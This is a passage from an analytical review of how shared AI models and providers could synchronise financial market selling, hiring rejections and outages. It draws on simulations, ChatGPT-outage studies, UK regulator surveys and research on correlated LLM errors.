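The AI advisers barely changed ordinary statistics such as the index's annual volatility, which was 19.5% without them and 19.7% when their clients owned 15% of the market. Their effect was clearer in fast crashes. Kohli replayed the actual returns of 2020, when the 20 shares fell 39.7%, and added advisers whose clients owned a tenth of the market, which deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, a slower decline, the advisers sold early and began buying back before the bottom,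 and the lowest point was about 1.5 points higher than without them.

Moving money between shares can still be dangerous, as it was for quantitative funds in August 2007. In Kohli's simulation, when advisers act strongly on their views, the worst 1% of five-day moves in a share relative to the index exceed 4.45%. A fund with positions worth eight times its capital would lose more than a third of that capital if all its positions moved that far the wrong way. Kohli's advisers never borrow, so the simulation can't show what would follow such a loss.

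### Spreading out the automatic rules

Kohli tested remedies by running the same simulated market twice, with and without each change, keeping the clients, opinions and underlying returns identical.

| Change | Effect on tail selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| Personal circumstances set 80% of the advice, up from 40% | +6% (±3) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Varied risk settings | −52% (±6) |
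| Limit on the advisers' combined trading | −35% (±4) |
| Slower trades, varied settings and the limit together | −63% (±4) |
| The same three, plus ten providers and somewhat more personal advice | −62% (±8) |

With varied risk settings, advisers use different volatility targets, loss thresholds and lengths of price history. If the twenty funds that all sell after a 5% drop had thresholds ranging from 3% to 12%, the same drop would trigger only some of them. The limit takes effect when the advisers' combined net trading passes 20% of a normal day's volume, and holds it to 10%. It applied on about 15% of days when used alone, but on less than 1% when used with the other two changes.

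The best remedy depends on the rule. When every adviser used a volatility target, varying the settings cut tail selling by 65%, while slower trading cut it by 19%. All the advisers observe the same volatility, which slower trading can't change, but varied settings stop them from responding to it identically. When every adviser used the loss rule, slower trading cut tail selling by 34%, while varying the thresholds had no clear effect. Clients with different portfolios already reach a 15% loss on different days, and a gradual sale is less likely to push the next client over the threshold.

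Kohli retested the combined remedy under 14 other sets of assumptions, and the reduction stayed between 59% and 70%. Clients seemed to lose nothing from the remedy, but the estimates of their returns are too noisy to support a stronger conclusion.

Kohli concludes that model diversity helps against crowding in individual shares, even if it doesn't prevent market-wide selling. The simulation only weakly supports this. Ten equal providers reduced the moves of shares relative to the index by at most 5%, with a margin of error of three percentage points. More personal advice reduced them by 10% to 15%.

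### Shared errors and shared rules

Adding providers does not protect the market when they all receive the same false information, as one would expect from Ross and colleagues' account of correlated models. When Kohli made all the advisers too pessimistic for five days, the index fell by 1.22% at the measured market shares and by 1.28% with ten equal providers.

When Kohli made only one provider's advice too pessimistic, the index fell by 1.05% if the provider served 80% of clients, 0.67% if it served 40% and 0.19% if it served 10%. Ross and colleagues say that adding providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures. That may be right for errors that all models share, but in Kohli's test an error in one provider's model did more than five times as much damage when the provider served 80% of clients as when it served 10%.

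Kohli also qualifies Ross and colleagues' result. When models can trade only one asset, any bias they share has to appear as buying or selling of the whole market, but when they can trade 20 shares, most of that bias appears as switching from one share to another. Ross and colleagues want regulators to audit how closely models' behaviour is correlated. However, across 240 simulated markets with random settings, Kohli found that the correlation of advisers' views explained only 12% of the differences in later tail selling, and provider concentration explained none. An index built from the advisers' total net trading, market volatility and the price effect of trades explained 56%.

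The other qualification is that traders can sell together without any of them being wrong. In the 2020 replay, volatility really had risen, and the advisers sold because their rules required it. Banks do much the same when they sell shares to stay within a risk limit, and better information wouldn't stop them.

Another simulation supports parts of both papers. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) asked three language models how they would trade a position under various conditions, then had hundreds of simulated agents follow the recorded answers. Other traders in the market bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value. A false headline about a regulator's investigation barely moved the price on its own, but when 200 agents followed DeepSeek's answers, the price fell by at least 5% in 92% of runs.

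Splitting those 200 agents among the three models left the rate at 92%, because all three usually sold on the headline. Mixing did help when the models disagreed about whether to sell. One of them never sold just because the price was falling. When a crash began elsewhere, 400 agents using DeepSeek's answers deepened it from 9.2% to 17.3%, but a mixed group of the same size deepened it only to 12.8%.

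Timing had a larger effect. When 400 agents each made a decision every four minutes, the headline caused a fall of at least 5% in every run. When their intervals ranged from one to ten minutes, a fall that large occurred in 13% of runs with 400 agents and 97% with 600. An automatic rule that sold any position after a 3% loss did far more damage than the models' own decisions. Under that rule, 400 of 450 shocks led to the price falling by more than half. Like Kohli's results, this suggests that supervisors should ask about an adviser's selling rules before they ask which model it uses.

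### What the simulated markets leave out

Both main papers rely on few repetitions. Ross and colleagues ran each version of their market with five random seeds, which set the simulation's chance events, but used only three for the false commentary. The commentary's effect is so large that more runs would probably not reverse it. Kohli used between three and 18 seeds. Tail selling in what appears to be the same standard market is 1.41% in one of Kohli's experiments and 1.95% in another, so small differences between separate experiments mean little. The comparisons of remedies are more reliable because both runs in each pair share the same chance events.

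Running a simulation only a few times is a bigger problem when the models adapt to each other. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which six AI forecasters predict a price that depends on their average prediction. When all six were copies of GPT-5 Mini, or all six were copies of Gemini 3 Flash, they predicted values at or near the true one. When a single copy of either model was placed among five copies of a trend-following model, it began following the trend too, and Gemini made the swings larger while earning more than the other five. When the six forecasters all used different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, so three or five runs of such a market could easily all go the same way.

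Kohli's main result also depends on the simulation's assumption that half of the advisers have a volatility target and three in ten have a loss rule. There is no good data yet on what real AI advisers do. If few of them have such rules, synchronised selling will be a smaller problem than in the simulation. The finding about shared views depends on assumptions too. A model that became pessimistic about shares in general, as in Kohli's test of false information, would make its clients sell the whole market even if no adviser had a risk rule.

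Neither market contains people who change how they trade once AI systems arrive. Experienced investors might buy what the advisers are selling, or sell before them, as some traders did to the portfolio insurers in 1987. Laboratory evidence on how people respond is mixed. *Bubbles in hybrid markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2018) found smaller bubbles when human traders expected algorithms in the market. In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues let students run simple trading robots while also trading by hand. Bubbles were as large and as frequent as with manual trading alone, and flash crashes and sudden price jumps were more common in the early rounds. These students chose their own robots, whereas the researchers controlled the algorithms in Farjam and Kirchkamp's experiment, so the students were closer to the position of a client with an AI adviser.

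## Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

Simulations have to assume how real investors use AI. Meng and Chen's formula for AI risk has the same difficulty, and they suggested studying a market during an AI vendor's outage. When ChatGPT goes down, every investor who uses it loses its advice at the same moment, while exchanges, brokers and news services keep running. If the outage is unrelated to the market, it serves as a natural experiment, and a sudden change in trading shows what effect ChatGPT had been having. For example, if volatility falls during the outage, ChatGPT was presumably adding to it beforehand.

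*Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* (Eaton, Green and colleagues, 2022) had already used outages at stockbrokers in this way. When Robinhood, a trading app, went down, the shares that small investors favoured became less volatile and easier to trade. The opposite happened when traditional retail brokers went down, so the effect depended on which investors dropped out. But a broker's outage stops its customers from trading, whereas ChatGPT's users lose only the advice and can still place orders.

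### Twenty-one outages

Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) examines 21 full outages of ChatGPT that overlapped with US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. The outages lasted 101 minutes on average, ranging from 16 minutes to a whole trading day. For each share, the study compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days. This controls for lasting differences between companies and for regular patterns within the trading day.

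OpenAI disclosed enough to identify the causes of 11 outages. These causes included software bugs and power failures at data centres, and none had a plausible connection with share prices. It is less certain that the other ten outages were unrelated to the market, since a burst of market news could conceivably send enough people to ChatGPT to overload it.

The study focuses on retail investors, individuals who trade for themselves. US brokers often fill retail orders away from the exchanges, at prices a fraction of a cent better than the public quote, and these odd prices make many retail trades recognisable. After excluding stocks that retail investors seldom trade, the study had 2,340 stocks and nearly 1.6 million five-minute observations.

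The table gives the main results. If outages had no effect, a result significant at the 10% level would still occur by chance up to one time in ten, so a lower significance level means stronger evidence.

| Measure | Change during outages | Significance level |
|---|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% | 5% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% | 5% |
| Disagreement about a share | Higher on all three measures | 1% |
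| Share's movement with its market or industry | Lower | 10% |
| One-sidedness of retail orders | No clear change | Not significant |
| Price impact of trades | −15% | 5% |
| Volatility within five minutes | −9.0% | 5% |
| Market-level volatility | −27.5% | 1% |

The drop in retail trading suggests that some individuals used ChatGPT when deciding what to trade. The drop was no longer significant when He dated each outage one day earlier. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes separate evidence that ChatGPT influenced whether people bought or sold. Soon after ChatGPT's release, retail trades began to line up with AI sentiment, a machine-generated rating of how favourable the information about a company is. That alignment fell away during outages.

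### Disagreement and common movement

Nobody can observe investors' opinions directly, so He infers disagreement from trading volume. If everyone interprets news the same way, the price can adjust with little trading, but people who disagree have a reason to trade with one another.

Two of the three measures subtract market-wide turnover from a company's retail turnover, the fraction of its shares that retail investors trade. These measures can rise, suggesting more disagreement, when everyone is simply trading less. Suppose retail investors trade 20 of every million shares in a company during five minutes, and the market-wide figure is 100. The difference is −80. If an outage reduces those numbers to 19 and 90, the difference rises to −71. The third measure avoids this problem by comparing retail volume with the amount that usually accompanies price movements of the same size. It also rose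 during outages, so the finding has some support.

The study measured how closely shares moved together by calculating how much of each share's movement its market or industry could explain. That proportion fell during outages, but the drop was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Excluding outages that coincided with major economic announcements strengthens the result, but it is no longer significant if outages that began before 10 a.m. are excluded.

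A second method, principal component analysis, finds the pattern of common movement that accounts for the most variation across many shares. Across the whole market, the strongest pattern explained 17.0% of the variation in returns at ordinary times and 11.4% during outages, a difference significant at the 1% level. For the balance of retail buying and selling, the strongest market-wide pattern explained 3.2% at ordinary times and 3.0% during outages, which is no real difference. Within industries, the figure for retail trading fell significantly, from 2.5% to 1.5%. Because prices across the market became much less synchronised while retail orders barely did, something besides retail herding probably contributed to the change in prices.

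Herding should make orders lopsided, with many more buyers than sellers or the reverse. Retail orders were no more lopsided when ChatGPT was working than when it was down. During outages, the balance between buying and selling swung more from one interval to the next, but by less than 2% of its usual variability. He interprets the steadier balance when ChatGPT was working as a sign of coordination. That is possible, but lopsided orders would be much stronger evidence.

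The largest effect was on volatility. The study splits a share's return into the market's return, the industry's difference from the market, and the share's difference from its industry. During outages, volatility fell by 27.5% for the market part, 20.6% for the industry part and 12.1% for the company part. According to He, ChatGPT turns independent mistakes, which would cancel out in a diversified portfolio, into common mistakes that don't.

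The 27.5% estimate warrants some caution because it rests on few distinct periods. The market's return is the same for every share, so the more than 104,000 observations cover at most 126 different stretches of market trading (21 outages and up to five comparison days for each). The statistical test allows for this, but a few turbulent comparison days could still have a large influence. For the outage of 20 March 2023, the comparison days came from the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The study repeats its analysis without outages that coincide with economic announcements, but it doesn't screen the comparison days in the same way. Its additional checks cover the company and industry components of volatility but not the market component. It's also hard to see how a 5.6% drop in retail volume could by itself remove more than a quarter of the whole market's volatility.

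### Overreaction or information

Trading alike is not necessarily harmful, because the traders may all be right. He therefore looked at prices after retail investors had sold heavily. After falling, the price should stay down if the sellers had good information and recover if they overreacted.

When ChatGPT was working, prices fell further in the 5 to 15 minutes after heavy retail selling and recovered within three to five days, as overreaction would predict. This pattern was weaker during outages, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level over periods of up to three days, and is not significant over five days. The evidence is stronger for the part of the selling that earlier orders and returns don't predict, where the three-day difference is significant at the 1% level. The difference is smaller for companies with a lot of recent news, perhaps because ChatGPT's answers vary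 more when there is more to discuss.

Retail buying fits the explanation less well. He reports that outages had no significant effect for retail buying, but the paper's results include one at the 1% level. Prices fell over the three days after heavy retail buying during outages, but not after heavy buying at ordinary times. By the study's own test, that looks like overreaction among people who had lost access to ChatGPT.

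Trading became cheaper during outages. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by 2.5% to 4.4%, depending on the measure, and the price moved 15% less after a typical trade. He attributes this to contrarian trading, in which people buy shares that have just fallen and sell shares that have just risen. In a falling market, their buying limits the fall. When ChatGPT was down, retail investors did more contrarian trading in response to overnight price changes, but not in response to changes over the previous few days.

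In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) observed a similar calm but explained it in almost the opposite way. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023. Xiaoxue He's list includes 11 outages from those months, so the two studies probably share several and are not fully independent evidence.

Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, estimates that trading volume fell by about 10% during ChatGPT outages, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, estimates about 6%. The decline appeared only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT for analysis rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had just released news, and larger among institutions than retail investors.

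Price impact and the variance of returns fell too, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that there was less informed trading. A dealer who buys from someone with better information tends to lose, because the price soon drops. When informed traders leave, prices move less after each trade and the market looks calmer, but prices also take longer to reflect new information. Lower price impact alone therefore can't show whether traders had stopped herding or informed traders were trading less.

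In an earlier version of the paper, *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (2024), Cheng, Lin and Zhao used the drop in each company's trading volume during outages to estimate how much AI-assisted trading its shares attract. They found that this trading made prices more informative in the long run.

### Whether both can be right

A shared source can make prices more informative and trading more erratic at the same time. *The Public Availability of Robinhood Holdings Data and Market Quality* reports that when outsiders lost access to data on which shares Robinhood's customers held, shares became less volatile and easier to trade, but their prices reflected information less efficiently. Xiaoxue He also cites Ecker and colleagues (2026), who found, using records of investors' questions to a major AI service, that AI use was associated with both more informed trading and lower liquidity.

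The two outage studies may partly describe different investors. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% a year more than those that didn't, and made prices more efficient, while other funds gained nothing. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI use on the investment site Seeking Alpha is associated with more informative retail trading. On the forum WallStreetBets, AI-assisted posts are associated with contagious sentiment and precede greater volatility. Institutions could have been using ChatGPT to read company reports while some individuals used it to reach the same hasty conclusion. But price impact and volatility depend on everyone's trades, so some of the calm that Xiaoxue He attributes to retail investors may come from institutions that had stopped trading.

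The two studies may also disagree because their outages happened at different times. In the model in *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, AI adds information to the market but also makes traders' errors more alike, so efficiency first rises with adoption and then falls. The paper estimates that for the companies most exposed to ChatGPT, the gains peaked about ten and a half months after its launch, around October 2023. All eight outages in Cheng, Lin and Zhao's study came before that, when the gains should still have been growing. But 14 of the 21 outages in the other study did too, so timing can explain only part of the disagreement.

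Cheng told Lee that the gain in efficiency depended on relatively few people using ChatGPT, and that if nearly everyone followed one tool there would "only be one voice in the market".

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* found that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 widened the gap between buying and selling prices, in contrast to the finding that losing the service makes trading cheaper. Italian analysts also issued fewer and less accurate forecasts. Losing ChatGPT for an afternoon mainly affects people trading at the time, but a longer ban also reduces the research available to everyone else.

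There is fairly good evidence that access to ChatGPT increased trading and short-term volatility in 2023 and 2024. The evidence that it made retail investors trade alike is weaker, and the evidence that they overreacted together is weaker still.

### When the service fails and the herd disperses

The outages show that two risks of sharing a model, simultaneous failure and herding, can work against each other. ChatGPT's users all lost the service at once, and the market became calmer. If Xiaoxue He is right about the cause, ChatGPT led investors to trade alike, and they traded more independently when it failed. A provider that never went down could then create more risk of herding than an unreliable one.

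This applies to advice more than to automated trading. A person without ChatGPT can still read the news and buy shares, but a fund whose AI places its trades may have to stop trading until the service returns. If enough such funds normally bought when prices fell, an outage could deepen a decline, much as the withdrawal of some high-frequency funds probably did in August 2007. None of the 21 outages happened during a crash, so they provide no evidence about this.

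The studies also cover only ChatGPT outages. Some investors may have switched to Claude or Gemini, in which case the results understate the effect of losing AI altogether. Competition among providers might also weaken the herding, since Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) found that models from six providers often disagreed about what a headline meant for a share, and that trading was higher when they disagreed more. Comparing failures of one provider with failures of several at once would help separate these effects. According to LeCompte (2026), Lu, Xu and Vulicevic have collected outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini up to November 2025 and classified them in this way in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*. However, they study how individual shares react to news, not whether investors trade alike.

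Both the models and their use have changed a great deal since 2024. In early 2023, ChatGPT couldn't look up live news or prices, so investors had to paste in whatever they wanted it to analyse. Xiaoxue He cites a survey for that year in which four in ten US retail investors used such tools or were open to using them. By August 2025, a survey had found that most retail investors were using generative AI to inform their financial decisions, according to Axios' *ChatGPT loves this bull market. Human investors are more cautious* (2025). A similar outage now might affect more trades, but more investors might also have a second model to consult.

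Neither outage study had records of individual accounts or of what people asked ChatGPT, so the studies can't show whether many investors sold the same stock because ChatGPT gave them the same answer or because they had seen the same headline.

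## How many firms share a supplier and how alike models are

The outage studies show that investors use ChatGPT, but they don't measure how many banks and insurers would be in trouble if it stopped working or gave them all the same wrong answer. That number depends on how many firms rely on one supplier for important work and how often models from different suppliers make the same mistakes. Regulators have tried to measure dependence on suppliers by surveying firms, and computer scientists have measured how alike models are by giving many of them the same questions.

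### What British financial firms buy from outside

Some of the best figures on dependence come from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, have surveyed firms about AI four times. They published the latest results on 26 October 2026 in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey.

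*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) gives further results. The table compares the new figures with those for 2024, some of which come from the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Firms decided for themselves which systems were "highly material", meaning especially important to the business.

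| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that come from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material systems that come from third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Highly material systems as a share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |
| Three largest providers' share of cloud suppliers (2026 includes other computing) | 73% | 79% |

The share of systems supplied by third parties rose most among highly material systems, from 35% to 53%. Highly material systems became a smaller share of the total, but Wraight reports that there were more of them than in 2024. If so, the number supplied by third parties grew by more than half. Part of the increase may reflect changes in who answered the survey, and the regulators cautioned that these changes and changes in the survey's scope limit comparisons between years.

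These are percentages of systems, not of firms. Ten firms reported 43% of the systems, while almost half of the respondents had ten or fewer systems each. A bank with 200 systems therefore affects the percentages as much as 20 firms with ten each.

A high third-party share also doesn't prove that firms use the same supplier. A hundred insurers could each buy claims software from a different vendor, although those vendors might all depend on the same AI provider.

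The survey's 79% figure for cloud is also hard to interpret because it could arise whether firms each use several suppliers or only one. Suppose each of 100 firms uses the same three big cloud companies and one small one. The big three then account for 75% of the relationships. A failure at any of them affects all 100 firms, but each firm still has three other suppliers. Now suppose 75 firms each use only one of the big three, 25 per company, and the other 25 firms each use a small one. The big three's share is again 75%, but a failure at one of them affects only 25 firms and leaves those firms with no cloud supplier.

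Firms may not know which situation they are in. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on contracts and assurances from the vendor. Forty percent of firms rated critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern at present, and 63% did so for the next one to three years.

What firms let AI do matters as much as where they buy it. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. But only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement. At most 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments. About 31% of all AI systems were in operations and IT, and no other area had more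 than 11%.

Few of these firms, then, have let an AI agent decide when to sell, which is reassuring because that kind of automatic selling caused most of the damage in Kohli's simulation. But the same 80% of firms used agents to support people's decisions, and people who read similar advice can make similar choices. The percentages also give a global bank and a small broker equal weight, so two firms could make up a tiny or a large part of the market.

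### Market shares for people and for firms

Estimates of ChatGPT's market share range from about half to four fifths, but they are based on web traffic, so they mainly reflect people using chatbots. They would miss a bank's program that sends loan applications to OpenAI through an API, because it doesn't visit a website. A company could dominate among consumers and have few banks as customers, or the reverse.

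The most neutral figures on firms' own choices are two years old. In the 2024 survey, the Bank of England and the FCA found that the top three suppliers accounted for 73% of reported cloud providers, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers. Firms' choice of model was thus much less concentrated than their choice of cloud. But foundation models made up only 17% of the AI uses that firms reported that year, so most of the models behind the 44% were of other kinds. In 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The two categories aren't identical, but the change is so large that the 44% is a poor guide to how concentrated the supply of language models is now.

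Neither survey figure measures how much work goes through each supplier. A company that provides a bank's spelling checker may count the same as one whose model helps set the bank's interest rates.

### Updates that reach every customer

A provider's update can also change many customers' systems at the same time. The Bank and the FCA run an AI Consortium of people from banks, insurers, technology companies and universities. At its February 2026 meeting, members said firms had limited control over vendors' updates, which often came at short notice, and knew little about how models were designed or when they would change, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

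Suppose ten lenders adopted the same model in different months, and each tested it carefully on its own applicants. If the provider then replaced the model with a week's notice, all ten would start using an untested version on the same day, so adopting the original at different times would not have protected them. They could avoid the forced switch by using a dated version of the model, for as long as the provider kept it available.

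A workshop on concentration reported to the June meeting on a survey of its members' professional contacts. The workshop found few alternative models or sources of computing power, and heavy reliance on software that suppliers host. The survey is weak evidence of how common such dependence is, because it covered only members' own contacts. Members spoke for themselves, not for their employers or the Bank.

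Another workshop, recorded in the June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), distinguished disruption that unfolds within minutes of an outage from a slower kind, in which correlated errors build up across firms. The slower kind might become apparent only when somebody compares several firms' results, which no bank can do alone because it sees only its own loans.

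### When two models are both wrong

A list of suppliers doesn't show whether their models would make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this using answers from more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions in school, university and professional subjects such as law, business and computer science. When two models both got a question wrong, Kim and colleagues checked whether they had chosen the same wrong answer. This avoids counting models as similar just because both answered correctly.

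On Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. Models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, most questions had ten options. The 349 models there agreed on 42% of their joint mistakes, compared with 12.7% expected from random picking.

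Kim and colleagues then estimated which model characteristics were associated with higher agreement. On Helm, having the same provider added only about two percentage points, and accuracy mattered far more. Their estimates imply agreement of about 74% for two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52% for two that were each one standard deviation less accurate.

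Shared origins mattered more on Hugging Face, where many entries are modified versions of the same few open models. A common architecture raised agreement by 7.6 points and a common developer by 6.6, compared with about five points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate. A bank choosing between downloadable models therefore has good reason to check what each one derives from, though it may gain little variety by switching companies among the leading commercial models.

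This is better evidence on providers than Ross and colleagues had from trading decisions. Like theirs, though, it looks more precise than it is because the pairs overlap, with each Helm model appearing in 70 of them.

The chance baseline is also too generous to the idea that models are unusually alike. Exam writers include wrong answers that look right. If three quarters of the people who missed a question fell for the same one, and the rest split evenly between the other two, any two of these people would agree about 59% of the time without ever having met. A mistake in the official answers would have a similar effect, since two accurate models would then be "wrong" together. The 60% therefore doesn't show that models have copied something from each other, or that they agree more than human experts would. (For creative tasks there is such a comparison. Wenger and Kenett, whom Kim and colleagues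 cite, found that models' responses were much more alike than people's.)

A bank that uses one model to check another can notice a mistake only if their answers differ, so the reason they agree matters little to it. The Helm results allow a rough estimate of how often models from different companies give different answers.

| Per 100 questions | Two models of average accuracy | Two models one standard deviation more accurate |
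|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59.1 | 79.6 |
| Different answers | 31.1 | 13.9 |
| Same wrong answer | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Share of one model's mistakes that the other exposes | 66% | 55% |

Better models leave fewer hidden mistakes overall, but checking with a second model exposes a smaller share of those that remain. Knight and Leveson suspected that testing had a similar effect on their students' programs.

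All of these models are old, and exam questions differ from bank work, so these results don't justify expecting 6.5 hidden mistakes per 100 loan applications from current models. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size, though at very high accuracy the few remaining "mistakes" may reflect flaws in the exam more than flaws in the models.

### The same people turned away

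When hiring models agree, every firm can turn down the same applicants. Kim and colleagues had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if every firm ranked applicants at random. When each firm picked one of the 20 models at random, around 20% of applicants got no interview.

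Using different models therefore made a big difference, but the firms' rankings were still far from independent. The 20 firms in this market had an exclusion rate of 20%, which is what five or six firms with separate random rankings would produce.

Some of that exclusion is correct. Every firm should turn down applicants who are plainly unsuited to the job, and a perfect ranking shared by all the firms would exclude 75%. In another simulation, where each firm could hire one person, firms did best when they used the latest models, even though those models tended to agree with each other more than randomly selected models would. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, enough extra accuracy can make up for the loss of a second opinion.

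Data on real decisions is harder to obtain because researchers usually can't follow one applicant from firm to firm. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) did so in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. Several of the same researchers had predicted in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that systems with shared components would fail the same people more often.

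Pymetrics had applicants play online games that measured traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in Pymetrics' database. The models, which were not language models, recommended about 58% of applicants, and employers probably rejected most of the others without a person considering them.

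Most employers had their own models, but 42 models served more than one employer. Twelve of the games were also the same for everybody, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. During that time, someone who had played while ill could be judged on the same poor results by every pymetrics employer they applied to.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received a negative recommendation for all four. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% (0.418⁴) would have. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% received one for all ten, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. Someone who made ten applications through pymetrics was therefore about as likely to be rejected for all of them as someone who made four independent applications. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each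 position's own rejection rate, and found that complete rejection was more common than independence would predict at every number of applications.

The result for four applications is more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people, about 3,600 of whom failed everywhere. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people.

To see whether applicants could have avoided rejection by applying elsewhere, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. The least successful of the 939 people with usable results still passed 52 models. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulation limited them to positions that had attracted similar applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

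It is harder to show that sharing a vendor caused this, because separate human recruiters would also often reject the same weak candidate. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Applicants in that experiment were rejected everywhere about as often as they would be if the firms decided independently. For example, 28.9% of those with four applications heard back from no firm, compared with an expected 33.3%.

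But the researchers in that experiment deliberately made the invented applicants about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for every firm to reject. Real applicants differ much more. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. Their data is strong evidence that pymetrics's models kept rejecting the same people, but weaker evidence that they would have done better if the employers had used different vendors.

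Hedden and Raghavan doubt that getting past screening to a human recruiter helps an applicant much if somebody else gets the job anyway. That is a fair point about harm to applicants, but it doesn't affect the measured correlation between screening decisions at different firms.

### What a second provider can and cannot fix

Counting how many firms share a supplier helps predict how many would stop at the same time, and measuring how often their models make the same errors helps predict how many would be wrong at the same time. Either number can be high while the other is low. In the table, ten banks use AI in three different ways and face a question that their models get wrong.

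| Arrangement | Banks that one provider's outage would stop | Banks that make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| All ten use one provider's model | 10 | Up to 10 |
| Each runs its own copy of one downloaded model | 0 | Up to 10 |
| Each uses a different provider | 1 | Depends on how similar the models are |

A regulator with a list of providers would see no danger in the second arrangement and might see none in the third. Bommasani and colleagues object to using market concentration as a measure of who gets rejected for the same reason, since models from one company can differ and models from different companies can agree.

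The number of firms that share a supplier is still the right measure for an outage. In May 2023, more than 60% of the 100 largest US companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used algorithms from one hiring vendor, HireVue. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a long outage at HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers. The delay would be the same however closely HireVue's judgments matched another vendor's.

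Adding a provider usually reduces outages more than mistakes. In the earlier example of a bank with two AI providers, where a tenth of the downtime had a shared cause, the second provider cut the time without any service roughly ninefold. Comparing answers from two average Helm models would cut unnoticed mistakes about threefold, and comparing answers from the more accurate pair would cut them slightly more than twofold.

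The advantage depends on how much infrastructure the providers share. If 40% of their downtime had a common cause, the second provider would cut total outages only by a factor of about two and a half, no better than it does with mistakes. The 2026 survey's figure of 79% for cloud and computing is a reason to check this before paying for a backup.

The bank also has to use the second provider differently for outages than for mistakes. Software can detect an outage, so it can send requests to the backup only when the main service stops answering. A backup used this way doesn't protect against mistakes, because the bank never consults it while the main model is still answering. To catch mistakes, the bank must put every question to both models, pay for both, and have someone settle the disagreements, which for two average Helm models would arise on 31 questions in every 100.

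Similarity between models has a benefit during an outage, because a backup that gives much the same answers as the main model can take over without changing whom a bank lends to. A backup that answers differently would be better at exposing the main model's mistakes, but switching to it might change the bank's decisions just when the failed provider's other customers were switching too.

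## Whether remedies for market crashes suit shared AI services

Paying for a second AI provider is a remedy from engineering. Financial regulators have spent almost forty years refining a different remedy, the trading halt or circuit breaker. It stops trading in a whole market for a set time after a steep fall. If firms that share an AI service get into trouble together the way investors crash a market, something like a halt should help them too.

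### Trading halts since 1987

The Brady task force recommended trading halts after the 1987 crash, and US exchanges adopted them the next year. A 250-point drop in the Dow closed the market for an hour, and a 400-point drop closed it for two. The halts first took effect on 27 October 1997, when the limits were 350 and 550 points. The first halt lasted half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in about 25 minutes, and the second halt ended the day early. Traders told SEC staff that fear of being locked in by the second halt had made people sell faster. The Dow regained 337 points the next day. By 1997 a 350-point drop was only about 4.5%, so the exchanges switched to percentages.

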